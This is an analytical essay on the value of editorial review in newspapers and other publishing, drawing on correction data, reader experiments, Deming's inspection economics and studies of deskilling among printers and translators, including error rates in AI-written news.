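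These rates make before-and-after comparisons very weak. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 flawed stories a year and corrects 2 per cent of them, or 20. If it cuts its copy desk and the number of flawed stories rises by a fifth, it will print about 24 corrections, and nobody could distinguish that from an ordinary year's total. If it instead makes complaining easier and corrects 3 per cent of the original 1,000, it will print 30 corrections even though it is no less accurate.

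Correction counts can also change because a newsroom handles corrections differently. After National Public Radio adopted a vigorous corrections policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. The *New York Times* averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate attributes the increase to the paper starting to invite complaints by email and a free telephone line. iMediaEthics' *Washington Post Ombudsman Admits Errors Still Go Uncorrected For Long Periods* reports that Alexander found hundreds of unanswered correction requests at the *Washington Post* in 2009, some of them from 2004, and was still complaining of a "snail's pace" that December. A count of the *Post*'s corrections in those years would therefore have shown very little about its copy desk.

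Newspapers also have a reason to publish few corrections. *Corrections dilemma: media retractions increase belief accuracy but decrease trust* reports an experiment in which people who saw a correction ended up with more accurate beliefs but less trust in the outlet that made it. Even so, *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text and Its Application* (2026), a study of software that detects factual errors, still treats the mistakes in newspaper corrections as representative of those that people make. Maier's figures give reason to doubt this, at least if editors admit some kinds of error more readily than others.

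Maier adds that error rates fall markedly when reporters recheck their work sentence by sentence and when reporters and editors are held accountable for their mistakes. This partly supports Dave Butler's view that a long line of editors makes reporters careless. But rechecking takes time, and reporters who must write more stories will not necessarily do it just because the copy desk is gone.

### What readers notice

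Fred Vultee, a former newspaper editor who teaches at Wayne State University in Detroit, tested whether readers notice editing at all. He found eight poorly edited articles that news organisations had actually published, then corrected their grammar, word use and style and made them clearer and better organised. Each of 119 students read four articles in the edited version and four in the original, with the versions assigned at random. The American Press Institute gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 24:

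| Rating | Unedited | Edited | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | 10.2 | 12.8 | 2.6 |
| Organisation | 12.4 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Writing | 11.6 | 14.2 | 2.6 |
| Value | 7.5 | 8.8 | 1.3 |

This is the best evidence that editing changes anything for readers, because the study used random assignment and the students judged the same stories. They didn't need special training to see the difference. According to The Journalist's Resource, the effect grew when Vultee left out journalism and communications students. Readers who thought the media were to their left or right also preferred the edited stories, while those who felt in tune with the media saw little difference.

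Some of the questions were directly about problems such as poor grammar, which may have made the students more attentive than ordinary readers. Vultee also tested only the part of copy editing that a reader can see. A student can notice a clumsy sentence but usually can't tell that a date is wrong or that a copy editor removed a libel, so the ratings leave out much of what a copy desk is for.

*If You Make a Mistake, Fix It*, Gramacho's study in Brazil, found a weaker effect with a health story. People read one of five versions, either on the news site G1 or in a WhatsApp message. Grammatical errors generally made no difference to how credible they found the story or whether they intended to get vaccinated, but on G1 they found a corrected version more credible than one with serious errors. Readers may well believe a badly edited story even if they think it's unprofessional.

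### Whether readers would pay

Vultee measured value by asking students whether they agreed with statements such as "Stories like this are worth paying for". Editing raised the value score by 1.3 points, half as much as it raised the score for professionalism, and the value score was still well below the middle of the scale. Men rated value almost the same with or without editing, although women rated the unedited stories significantly lower. Students who got most of their news from the internet, the readers newspapers were trying hardest to win, valued the edited stories less than other students did.

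The students didn't have to pay anything, so their ratings can't be converted into revenue. If a copy editor costs a newspaper $80,000 a year and a subscription brings in $100, the editor has to win or keep 800 subscribers to cover that. An extra 1.3 points might be enough at a paper with half a million subscribers but not at one with 5,000. Vultee himself wrote that managers who move money from editing to reporting "are making economically rational decisions".

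Abraham Hyatt, a former editor of the technology site ReadWrite, thought that copy editing had driven readers away from his site. When Vice Media advertised in 2014 for a freelance copy editor for its upcoming news website, he advised the company not to hire one. According to his account, quoted in Beaujon (2014), publishing slowed almost to a halt and monthly traffic fell by half after ReadWrite took on two copy editors. Hyatt fired them, and said that in about eight months nobody had commented on the clean copy.

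Vultee, in *More advice for Vice*, replied that anecdotes are entertaining "but the evidence says otherwise". ACES, the American association of editors, had supported his study and published his reply, so he had an interest in the question. Still, he is right that Hyatt's story proves little. A website's traffic can halve for many reasons, and readers seldom write in to praise a story for having no mistakes. Vultee admitted that he did not know whether copy editors had driven ReadWrite's readers away, but he doubted that the editors were to blame if nobody had made the deadlines clear to them.

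Hyatt and Vultee were mostly talking about different things. Hyatt complained about delay, but Vultee's students received the edited and unedited stories at the same time. Vultee's experiment shows that readers prefer an edited story if they get it just as quickly. It didn't test whether they would rather have an unedited story at noon than an edited one at two o'clock, which is closer to the choice Hyatt faced.

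A quick edit for the worst problems might satisfy both of them. Vultee recommended working on clarity and structure rather than fussing over hyphens. A study ACES announced in September 2026 similarly found that readers are more likely to notice and value editing when it improves how a text is organised and understood.

### AI-written news, with and without an editor

Recent evidence on AI-written news concerns factual errors more than style. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025) ran 186,000 articles from the websites of about 1,500 newspapers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged about 9 per cent as wholly or partly AI-written. The researchers then checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written, and found at least one false or invented claim in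 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones.

*The Advocate-Messenger*, a local newspaper, published an article about its own history that said it printed five days a week, when it printed two. Anyone on its staff could have corrected this from memory. The *Suncoast News* published quotations from a Board of Commissioners meeting that do not match the transcript. Catching that error would have required someone to check the transcript.

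Russell and colleagues could not see who, if anyone, had edited the articles, so the gap between 41 and 5 includes any difference in editing as well as the effect of AI. Pangram flagged 9.3 per cent of articles at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 per cent at larger ones. If smaller newspapers also have fewer editors, some of the gap between 41 and 5 may come from less editing rather than from AI.

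The 5 per cent figure for human-written articles does not mean that newspapers are more accurate than when Maier found errors in about half of stories. Maier asked people with first-hand knowledge of the events. An outside checker can compare a story with public records but has no way to know that a reporter got a shopkeeper's age wrong.

In December 2025 the *Washington Post* introduced podcasts that AI software writes for each listener from the paper's articles, without an editor's check. Managers had a direct warning before the release. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, reports that between 68 and 84 per cent of the scripts failed in three rounds of internal tests. Testers were told to fail a script when in doubt, so these figures probably overstate the share with serious errors. But staff also found invented quotations, and the review concluded that more small changes to the software's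 instructions were unlikely to help much.

The product team recommended a release anyway, with a label saying the podcasts were experimental and could contain errors. In its app, the paper tells listeners to "verify information" against the original articles, according to NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create personalized podcasts* (2025). The testers had reviewed a sample competently and found the problem, but they did not have the authority to stop the release. The remaining checking was left to listeners, who had presumably chosen a podcast so that they would not have to read the articles.

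*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) describes a newsroom that did have an editor. For 14 weeks, five journalism students used an AI tool to turn articles into scripts for short videos, and a faculty member reviewed every video before publication. The students typically rewrote about half of a script but still accepted meaningless phrases and an unsuitably cheerful tone, which the editor caught. Two professional television journalists who tried the tool in a separate study also accepted poor suggestions. Wang and colleagues think they did so because they were new to the video format and treated the software as the expert.

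This suggests that a person who works with the tool is a poor substitute for an editor who comes to the result fresh. But the group was tiny, the editor was one of the researchers, and they did not count the errors she caught or missed. The team published 16 of its 26 videos, but the other ten were not all rejected, because some were still in progress when the study ended.

### How far the evidence goes

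Managers can't use a steady number of corrections to show that a cut did no harm, because the number would probably stay steady even if errors rose by a fifth. Copy editors have good evidence that readers can tell when a story hasn't been edited, but none that readers cancel subscriptions over it. Cutting a copy desk very likely lets more errors through, given the work copy editors do and what editors in Washington and Orlando saw. The size of the increase is unknown and probably depends on how much other work the remaining editors have.

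A newspaper could measure the effect of a cut at modest cost by repeating Maier's survey before and after it. With about 390 replies from sources in each period, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the share of flawed stories from 50 to 60 per cent. It would also need to compare its results with those of a similar paper that had made no cut, in case accuracy was changing everywhere. Vultee suggested to Vice that a paper could save the raw and edited versions of a dozen or so stories and show them to readers, which would be even cheaper. An editor could also compare the two versions of each story and count how many changes corrected a fact.

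## Why budget decisions fall on review first

Managers who cut their copy desks knew how much they would save but did not estimate what the extra errors would cost. Factories face a similar choice when they decide whether to inspect the parts they buy. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese managers from 1950, gives a rule for making this choice in *Calidad, productividad y competitividad* (1989), the Spanish edition of his *Out of the Crisis*. He generally wanted companies to inspect less, so his rule is unlikely to reflect a bias toward inspection.

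### Deming's inspection rule

A factory can test each part when it arrives, or wait and repair any finished product that fails its final test. Let p be the average share of parts that are defective, k₁ the cost of testing one part, and k₂ the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting a product that contains a bad one. Testing a part costs k₁ and saves an average of p × k₂ in repairs. The factory has to replace bad parts either way, so that cost cancels out. It should test every part if p is greater than k₁ / k₂, and none if p is smaller. It has no reason to test only half of them, because each part has the same chance of being bad.

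One television maker spent 30 cents testing each integrated circuit, although only about 1.5 in 10,000 were faulty. Replacing a faulty circuit later cost $30, so each test saved less than half a cent on average. Each television had 60 circuits, and Deming calculated that the testing wasted nearly $18 per set, almost a tenth of the cost of making it.

The calculation can also favor checking. William Latzko, who worked at the Irving Trust Company in New York, gave Deming an example in which checking a transaction costs 25 cents and correcting an error later costs $500. If one transaction in 1,000 contains an error, checking saves an average of 50 cents per transaction, twice what it costs. But Deming adds that a checker may find only half of the errors, or two-thirds at best. If the checker finds half, the saving falls to 25 cents, the same as the cost of the check.

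Deming limited the rule to one kind of part, for which the supplier provides replacements. The factory must test the finished product before it leaves the plant, and the product must fail if the part is bad and pass if the part is good. The share of bad parts must also be in statistical control, meaning that it varies only by chance around a steady average. If it varies more than that, the rule still works as long as every delivery is on the same side of the break-even point.

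A copy desk doesn't meet these conditions. Nobody checks a story again after the last editor has read it, so an error that gets through reaches the public, and the cost is no longer just that of fixing it. Deming wrote that once a defective product reaches a customer, the repair is only a small part of the cost, and that the loss of future business can be enormous but is impossible to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls the rule "logically unimpeachable" but also objects that most of the cost of a defect is damage to a company's reputation, which is hard to quantify.

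### Who bears the loss

To apply the rule to a review layer, one has to allow for errors that reviewers miss and for losses that fall on other people. Review pays the organisation that runs it when

p × d × s × L > c

where p is the share of items that contain an error, d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and L is the total loss from an escaped error. The borne share, s, is the fraction of that loss that falls on the organisation, and c is the cost of reviewing one item. *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections*, a letter in the journal *Operations Research*, similarly bases the decision on the cost of a failure and the chance of detecting it.

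Suppose that 5 per cent of a publisher's articles contain an error, reviewers catch 60 per cent of these errors, an escaped error costs $400, and reviewing an article costs $10. Review then prevents an average loss of $12 per article, $2 more than it costs. But if the publisher bears only a quarter of the loss, review saves it only $3 per article. A publisher that calculated this correctly would abolish review and gain $7 per article, while readers and the people it writes about would lose $9. The publisher would have to bear at least 83 per cent of the loss to have a purely financial reason to keep its reviewers.

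Newspapers probably bear little of the loss from most of their errors. If a story gives the wrong date for a public meeting, the readers who miss the meeting bear most of the loss. Maier found that most errors go uncorrected, so newspapers usually avoid even the embarrassment of a correction. Some organisations gain from their errors, as Michigan's unemployment agency did when wrongful fraud findings brought in penalty income.

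Automation can make review look even less worthwhile. If a new tool cuts the error rate from 5 to 1 per cent, reviewers have to read five times as many articles to catch one error, and the cost of each error they catch rises from $333 to $1,667. This assumes that they still catch 60 per cent of errors, although detection rates tend to fall when errors are rare. At $1,667 per error caught, even a publisher that bears the full $400 loss from each ordinary error would be right to stop reviewing if ordinary errors were the only kind.

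### Rare disasters and clean years

But some errors cost far more than $400. Suppose that one article in 100,000 contains an error that would cost $5 million if it got out, such as a libel that ruins somebody's business. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of these too, review prevents an average of $30 per article in disaster losses alone. The value of a $10 review then looks like this:

| Losses that review prevents, per article | Value to everyone together | Value to a publisher that bears a quarter |
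|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors, 5 per cent of articles | $12.00 | $3.00 |
| Ordinary errors, 1 per cent of articles | $2.40 | $0.60 |
| Ordinary errors at 5 per cent, plus disasters | $42.00 | $10.50 |
| Ordinary errors at 1 per cent, plus disasters | $32.40 | $8.10 |

Review is now well worth its cost at either error rate. But the publisher would keep it only at the higher rate, where the publisher's gain is just 50 cents per article. The table assumes that the new tool leaves disasters as common as before, but they could become more or less common. The table may also overstate the publisher's share, because an uninsured company with $1 million in assets can't pay more than a fifth of a $5 million loss.

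Suppose the publisher puts out 10,000 articles a year, uses the new tool and stops reviewing. It saves $100,000 a year. In a year without a disaster, the extra ordinary errors cost $24,000, so even a publisher that bore the whole loss would seem $76,000 better off. Counting disasters, the decision costs everyone together an average of $224,000 a year.

The publisher has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no disaster in five years, because 0.99999 multiplied by itself 50,000 times is about 0.61. Keeping its reviewers would have raised that chance to 82 per cent. A clean record is the most likely result with or without review, so it is weak evidence of whether the reviewers were needed. A manager who initially thought the danger was as likely to be real as not should still put the chance that it is real at 38 per cent after five clean years. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one disaster,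 the publisher would have to go without review for about 30 years, longer than most managers stay in a job.

Other publishers' experience can be just as misleading. If 100 publishers of this size dropped review, about 61 of them could report no disasters after five years, which would encourage a manager considering the same cut. An insurer covering all 100 would see about ten disasters a year, compared with four if they had kept their reviewers, and could notice the difference fairly quickly. No single publisher has enough data to do that.

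### What managers see and reward

Even managers who understood these odds might gain little by acting on them. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, titled after a remark by an engineer at a car company, Repenning and Sterman (2001) found that most organisations they studied rewarded people who rescued troubled projects over people who prevented the trouble, and that the rescuers rose into senior management and promoted others like themselves.

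Repenning and Sterman argue that delay makes this hard to correct. When managers demand more output, employees find the time by skipping maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises at once, but the harm appears only after a "grace period". By then, managers seldom connect it with the pressure they applied. In one example, employees must do six more hours of productive work a week. They get two by taking fewer breaks and four by cutting training and improvement work. Managers can't see where the hours came from, so they conclude that their staff had been slacking for six hours a week rather than two, and apply more pressure.

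A newspaper that halves its copy desk also may not see more errors right away. Reporters who have answered copy editors' questions for years will probably keep checking what the editors used to ask about, at least for a while, but new reporters won't have learned to.

The theory rests on computer simulations and more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil. Repenning and Sterman first developed it from two improvement programmes at one carmaker, then saw the same pattern in almost every organisation they studied. *The Capability Trap*, a later conference paper, applies it to a fatal bridge collapse in Minnesota and to American health care. These cases make the mechanism believable, but they don't show how common it is.

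The theory also fits review only in part. Repenning and Sterman treat repairing defective products as working harder, and removing the cause of the defects as an investment. A copy editor who silently corrects the same mistake every night is working harder in this sense, while one who gets the reporter to stop making it is investing. A newspaper that counts only corrected errors will miss the errors the second editor prevents.

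Employees also respond to what managers can measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled an employee who divides limited attention among several tasks. Suppose an editor both produces and checks articles, and receives a bonus for each one produced. If the two tasks are equally tiring per hour, the bonus will draw time away from checking. A fixed salary removes this incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that it can be the best contract even when output is easy to count, if the employee also has important work that is hard to measure.

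They also conclude that an employer should make one person responsible for each task, and should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another. This is a good argument for a separate copy desk. The *New York Times* and McClatchy instead combined checking with other work. Managers can count published articles and see whether they went out on time, but they can't easily count the errors an editor would have found with another ten minutes.

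The same reasoning applies to managers, whose bosses can see spending and output every month but rarely see an error rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom derived their conclusions mathematically, so the conclusions hold if the assumptions do. They also cite studies which found that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than independent agents, when sales performance was hard to measure. That finding fits the model but isn't about reviewers. An editor who takes pride in accuracy may check carefully without a bonus, so the size of the effect in a newsroom is unknown.

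Readers could correct the imbalance by paying more for well-checked work, but only if they could recognise it. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof explained why quality tends to disappear from a market when buyers can't see it. Buyers of used cars can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a price that reflects the risk of getting a bad one. Many owners of good cars find this price too low and decide not to sell, according to the economics website Econlib.

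A publisher can also stay in the market and lower the quality of its news. Suppose a month of checked news is worth $12 to a reader, a month of unchecked news is worth $8, and checking costs $3 per subscriber. If half of all newspapers check their stories but readers can't tell which, readers will pay about $10 for any of them. A paper that stops checking saves $3 per subscriber and can still charge $10. Once every paper has stopped, readers pay $8, and each gets news worth $4 less than checked news, while the papers save only $3 per subscriber.

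Akerlof's article presents a theoretical model with illustrations from markets such as insurance, and he did not test it on newspapers. Readers can also notice some of the quality of editing, since Vultee's students noticed better style and organisation. A newspaper under pressure therefore has more reason to keep that kind of editing than the checking of dates and sources. Akerlof also noted that markets develop remedies such as warranties. A newspaper can promise to correct its errors, but a reader can't easily tell whether it keeps the promise.

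### Drift towards the safety limit

An organisation can become unsafe without any manager deciding to make it so. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes an organisation as moving within three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and accidents. Managers push it away from financial failure, which the safety researcher David Woods calls "faster/better/cheaper pressure", according to Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021). Employees push it away from overwork by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the organisation towards the accident boundary, which people usually can't locate exactly until they have crossed it.

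Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, harbour and timetable worked in different departments and companies, and each tried to save time or money. Their decisions reduced the ship's stability and changed how it docked, but none of them could see how their own choice combined with the others. This is especially dangerous where several checks protect against the same error. A newspaper's city editor may shorten the first reading of a story because the copy desk will read it later, while the copy chief shortens the second because the city editor has already read it.

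The argument rests largely on accident investigations and court reports, including those on Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Chernobyl, and on Rasmussen's own field studies. Investigators work backwards from a disaster and nearly always find cost-cutting that contributed to it. To learn how dangerous such cost-cutting usually is, one would also have to study ferry companies that did it and lost no ships.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people come to accept a growing risk. After several space shuttle flights, engineers found that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for this damage. The shuttle had come back safely each time, and engineers and managers came to classify the damage as an acceptable risk. They then compared new damage with what they had already accepted, not with the original design.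 Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In January 1986 a seal failed after a very cold night, and all seven people aboard *Challenger* died.

Vaughan drew on NASA's records and on interviews, and found that most of those involved had followed the rules. This counts against the simple story that managers knowingly gamble with safety to save money. The study is very detailed but covers only one organisation. A similar process may explain how newspapers came to publish web stories without a copy edit. An editor who skips the check on a busy night and hears no complaint has some reason to skip it again, and within a few years new staff may not know there was ever a rule.

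American newspapers were cutting nearly everything, and they cut copy editors only slightly faster than reporters. These five theories would predict a much larger gap between review and other work. They are probably better at explaining why managers felt safe making these cuts, and why few reversed them, than at predicting how many editors would lose their jobs.

### The case for less inspection

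Deming would have had some sympathy with the managers. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points* gives his third point for management as "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality". He argued that inspection comes too late, because the product is already good or bad by the time an inspector sees it. Inspectors also miss defects when they are bored and tired, and they often disagree about what counts as one. Above all, a factory that relies on inspectors is planning to make defective products, when it could spend the money on finding out what causes the defects.

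Deming also thought that extra inspectors could make matters worse. One inspector told him about a critical part that needed five signatures. He inspected the part only if he was the first to sign. Otherwise he assumed that the first person had inspected it, and signed. Deming also describes a printer that had every proof read 11 times and was still overwhelmed by errors and complaints, because each reader relied on the other ten. If each of them had worked independently and caught only a quarter of the errors, 4 per cent would have survived all 11 readings.

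Dave Butler had a point, then, when he complained about how many people checked each story. A newspaper that replaced six casual readings with two careful ones could well become more accurate. But Deming was criticising shared responsibility, not duplication as such. For critical calculations, he recommended that two people each do the work without seeing the other's results, and that a machine compare the two sets. This is expensive, but neither person can leave the work to the other.

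Better processes can prevent some errors. Deming describes a state office that issued car ownership documents with misspelled names and wrong serial numbers. Its supervisor believed that only one error in seven came back for correction, and that those alone cost the state $1 million a year. She had found a $10,000 program that would flag inconsistencies as a typist filled in the form. Deming would have made the form clearer and taught the typists what counted as an error before buying the program. A newspaper could similarly use software to compare the names and figures in a story with the reporter's notes before anyone edits it.

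Deming made an exception to this approach for work in which mistakes are inevitable but intolerable, such as the paperwork of banks and insurance companies. News is closer to such paperwork than to making televisions, because each story contains new facts and nobody can perfect the process by repeating it. Even factories have often failed to reach his goal. Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology at a manufacturer, tested Deming's rule on several examples from production. Full inspection saved money where the rule called for it, but in several cases the process never improved enough for full inspection to stop. Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, notes that final inspection has never completely disappeared, even in the car industry.

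### When to remove review, and what to put in its place

An organisation can justify removing a review if the review costs more than the losses it prevents, counting everyone's losses and the rare disasters, and if the organisation has measured its error rate and found it steady. Neither a low number of complaints nor a few years without a scandal can replace that measurement.

For parts whose quality is unpredictable, Deming recommends a set of rules by Joyce Orsini. If a defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, the factory should inspect everything. If it costs between 10 and 1,000 times as much, the factory should inspect 200 parts from each delivery, and the rest only if it finds a defect. If it costs less than 10 times as much, the factory can skip inspection. A publisher with a new writing tool is much like a factory with an unreliable supplier. In the example above,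 an ordinary error costs 40 times as much as a review, so sampling would be enough. A $5 million disaster costs 500,000 times as much, so the publisher would have to read everything.

It could save a great deal if it knew where the disasters were likely to be. If they all occurred in the tenth of its articles that accuse somebody of wrongdoing, reviewing only those 1,000 articles would prevent just as many disasters and cost $10,000 a year instead of $100,000. Targeted review would be worth about $292,000 a year after its cost, compared with $224,000 for reviewing everything. This is a strong argument for cutting review selectively, but it depends on choosing the right articles, and a routine business story can also contain a libel. If fewer than about 77 per cent of the potential disasters were in the chosen tenth, full review would be the better choice.

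The publisher should also keep sampling the articles it no longer reviews, because its error rate may change. Deming insisted that a factory that stops inspecting incoming goods must still check some of them. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a method by H. F. Dodge that would work here. Inspectors check every item until a set number in a row are free of defects, then check only a fraction, and return to checking everything as soon as they find a defect. The cost models in *Economic models for single sample acceptance sampling plans* (Fink and Margavio, 1994) can help managers decide whether to bring inspection back when quality declines.

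Suppose the publisher reviews every article until 100 in a row are clean, then reviews one in ten until it finds an error, which returns it to full review. If its reviewers catch every error in what they read, they will read about 23 per cent of all articles when the error rate is 1 per cent, and about 95 per cent when it is 5 per cent. The amount of review rises and falls with the error rate without a new budget decision.

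Baudin shows how little sampling helps against rare errors with the example of a factory that receives 1,000 parts a day from a supplier with three known defects in a million. Inspecting 260 of the parts raises the chance that the day's delivery contains no defect from 99.6 to 99.7 per cent. Baudin would instead use devices that check every part during production, and would respond to a single defect by inspecting everything until the supplier has fixed the problem.

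An organization can return to full inspection only if it still has enough inspectors. The publisher in the example needs enough reviewers to check 2,300 articles in an ordinary year, but 9,500 if the error rate rises to 5 per cent. It could move the extra reviewers to other work and call them back when the sample turns up errors. If it has laid them off, it can still find out that its articles are getting worse, but it will have too few reviewers to check them all.

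## How review work loses its skill

People can lose skills they don't use, so reviewers whom a publisher moves to other work and calls back two years later may be worse at reviewing than when they left. This is one form of deskilling. Another is when managers redesign a job so that it needs less skill and judgement.

### Braverman and the printers

Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers separate the planning of work from its execution. A craft worker decides how to do a job and then does it. Managers learn the worker's method, build it into instructions or machines, and leave the worker with the remaining steps. Those steps require less training, so employers can pay less for them and replace workers more easily.

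But new technology can also create complex work that takes more education, according to Lewis's *Impact of Technology on Work and Jobs in the Printing Industry* (1997). *Technological Change and the Division of Labor* (1989), a study of meatcutters in food shops, found that new technology could raise or lower workers' skills. *Apprenticeship and deskilling in Britain, 1850–1914* reports that critics have also faulted Braverman for leaving out workers' resistance and the local conditions that can slow or change deskilling.

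Printing is a hard test for Braverman, because printers were among the most skilled manual workers and had strong unions. In *Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft*, Wallace and Kalleberg (1982) analysed industry data from 1931 to 1978 and found that printers' skill had declined, largely because firms had moved to methods more reliant on expensive machinery, such as computerised typesetting. Falling profit margins after the Second World War had led many large firms to buy these machines. This supports Braverman and connects the loss of skill to cost pressure. However, much else changed over those 47 years, so the effect of the machines is hard to isolate. The study also concerns craft printers, so it provides little evidence about any skilled jobs that the new technology created elsewhere.

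Resistance seems to have protected printers' incomes better than their skills. *Accounting for Labor's Share* (Kalleberg, Wallace and Raffalovich, 1984) found that stronger unions raised the share of the industry's income that went to workers between 1946 and 1978. Unions also won contract rules that delayed job losses, but printers' work became simpler during much of this period.

In 1995 Lewis interviewed 48 people, most of them at six printing firms in the American Midwest, about the change from manual to electronic "stripping". Stripping is the assembly of text and pictures into pages, which workers had done by layering film negatives on a lit table. Some workers liked the change. One, whom Lewis calls Pete, enjoyed having to solve new problems every day. Another worker, Samson, said that when the computer got something wrong, "You're helpless."

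Dave, a skilled worker who still used the light table, spent much of his time fixing mistakes in pages the computer had produced, because this was cheaper than running them through it again. He found the repairs "not challenging" and missed controlling how a page fitted together.

Dave's employer had dismissed many of its traditional strippers, while another firm was retraining its strippers in order of seniority. The technology was much the same, so the difference came from management and its relations with the union. The second firm's supervisor said it was easier to teach computing to a printer than printing to somebody who knew computers. The software had not made the old knowledge worthless, which counts against the simplest version of Braverman's thesis.

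### The end of the proofreaders

Before newspapers had computers, a journalist typed a story on paper and a compositor typed it again on a typesetting machine. The second typing introduced mistakes, so a proofreader compared the result with the original. In the mid-1970s newspapers in New York City began to set type by computer. Once journalists could type their stories straight into the system, newspapers no longer needed most of their compositors, or the proofreaders who checked the compositors' work.

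Newspapers had a good reason to do this, because it removed a source of errors along with the people who corrected them. But compositors and proofreaders also read the stories, and could query a wrong name or date that the journalists had missed. Without them, the paper printed whatever the copy desk sent, and copy editors had to catch the typing errors too.

Hochwald's dissertation on the New York newspapers found that skilled manual jobs, traditionally held by men, gave way partly to clerical "women's work" and partly to professional and technical jobs. Both Braverman and his critics could find support in that result. Hochwald did not study errors, so it is only an inference that newspapers became less accurate when the proofreaders left.

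### Taking the judgement out of checking

Copy editing lost some of its skill in similar ways. An editor in a distant hub has to look up what a local colleague would know. Roy Peter Clark, a writing teacher in St. Petersburg, Florida, wanted copy editors there who knew that 62nd Avenue South runs parallel to 62nd Avenue North. An editor elsewhere can check a street on a map, but only if something about the address seems wrong. Editors who lack knowledge can also introduce errors. One changed "Froot Loops" in Clark's own article to "Fruit Loops", and Poynter had to correct it. Clark wrote in Poynter (2017) that careful readers were seeing more mistakes in newspapers, but he admitted that he had no data. The five papers that outsourced their copy editing showed no general rise in corrections.

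Fixed templates remove other decisions. If the page design already sets the length of a story and its headline, the editor fills the space and has less reason to ask whether the story deserves that space. With McClatchy's AI tool, editors similarly choose an audience, a length and a format. Templates save time and prevent some mistakes. Editors who always use them plausibly get worse at judging a story as a whole, but this too is an inference.

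Reviewers who are paid by the item lose money when they stop to settle a doubt. Suppose a freelance editor earns $5 per article and usually takes ten minutes, or $30 an hour. A 20-minute phone call to settle a doubt costs the editor $10 in lost earnings, twice the fee for the article. Editors paid this way earn more if they have fewer doubts. Most copy editors have had salaries, which protected them from this pressure, but translators are often paid by the word or by the minute of video.

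### Translators who correct machines

Many translators now do "post-editing", which means correcting machine translations. More than 30 per cent of European translation businesses used machine translation in 2023, and more than half did in 2025, according to *The status of post-editing in the language industry*, which cites an annual industry survey.

*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of members of Quebec's association of professional translators. More respondents agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting from translation to post-editing. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29 per cent were thinking of it and another 18 per cent were undecided. Only 175 of about 2,750 members finished the survey, and those most worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. Quebec translators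 also face strong competition from software, because most of their work is between English and French, which machines translate relatively well.

Pay has fallen as the work has changed. One subtitler told the *Financial Times* that an agency cut its rate from about $5 to $1.50 per minute of video after switching to post-editing, according to AI Directory's *AI tools changing translation work cutting demand for humans*. To earn the same hourly income, the subtitler would have to work more than three times as fast. A translator of legal and academic texts reported a cut of about half, which requires about twice the speed. These may be extreme cases. In a survey by the translation company GTS Translation, translators who discounted post-editing most often took 10 to 30 per cent off their rates. Even a 30 per cent discount means working 43 per cent faster to earn the same hourly income.

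That would be fair if machine translation reduced the translator's time as much as it reduced the agency's costs. But only 12 per cent of the translators in the GTS survey said that machine translation was of high quality, while 66 per cent called it acceptable but in need of significant work. Proper checking is also slow because the translator has to compare the machine's version with the original. Someone translating from scratch has to work out what every sentence means, but a post-editor can accept a machine translation that sounds natural without doing so.

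*Translators work related quality of life survey report 2025* (2025) covers a summer 2024 survey supported by ITI, the British Institute of Translation and Interpreting. Translators who did more post-editing reported less control over their work, lower well-being and less fair pay, but they also enjoyed post-editing more. The survey can't show that post-editing caused the lower scores, since translators with few other clients may have to accept more of it. ITI (2026) adds that well-being was lower among post-editors who had unclear rates and little say in how they worked, which suggests that the terms of the job matter as well as the task.

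*Love's labour's found* (Penet, Walker and Lambert, 2026) uses survey answers that 216 freelance translators in the UK gave in October 2023. The translators were very unhappy with their earnings and prospects, and reported more intense work and less autonomy. Yet they were fairly positive about some aspects of how they used their skills, and most still found the work fulfilling. Braverman's thesis fits what they said about pay and autonomy better than what they said about skill.

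All of these surveys relied on translators' accounts of their working lives. None counted the errors in finished translations, so they can't show whether translators who have to work twice as fast leave more mistakes in. Working faster very likely does lead to more mistakes, but how many more is unknown.

### Where new reviewers learn

Today's post-editors mostly learned to translate before they had to correct a machine. In the Quebec survey, 49 per cent of those who reported their experience had worked for at least 21 years, and only 2 per cent for two years or less. Bowker and Rodrigues also asked whether AI had changed translators' willingness to supervise students on work placements. Of the 48 people to whom the question applied, 13 were no longer willing, ten were less willing, 18 were as willing as before and seven were more willing. The sample is small, but a placement is one of the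 few ways a student can have an experienced translator go through their work.

Training in printing broke down for a different reason. A union steward told Lewis that the unions had once run their own printing schools, with senior members as teachers, but could not keep up with the variety of new software. The production manager at the same firm preferred to hire vocational graduates two or three years after they had finished training. This works for one firm as long as others hire beginners, but if every firm waited, there would soon be no experienced graduates to hire.

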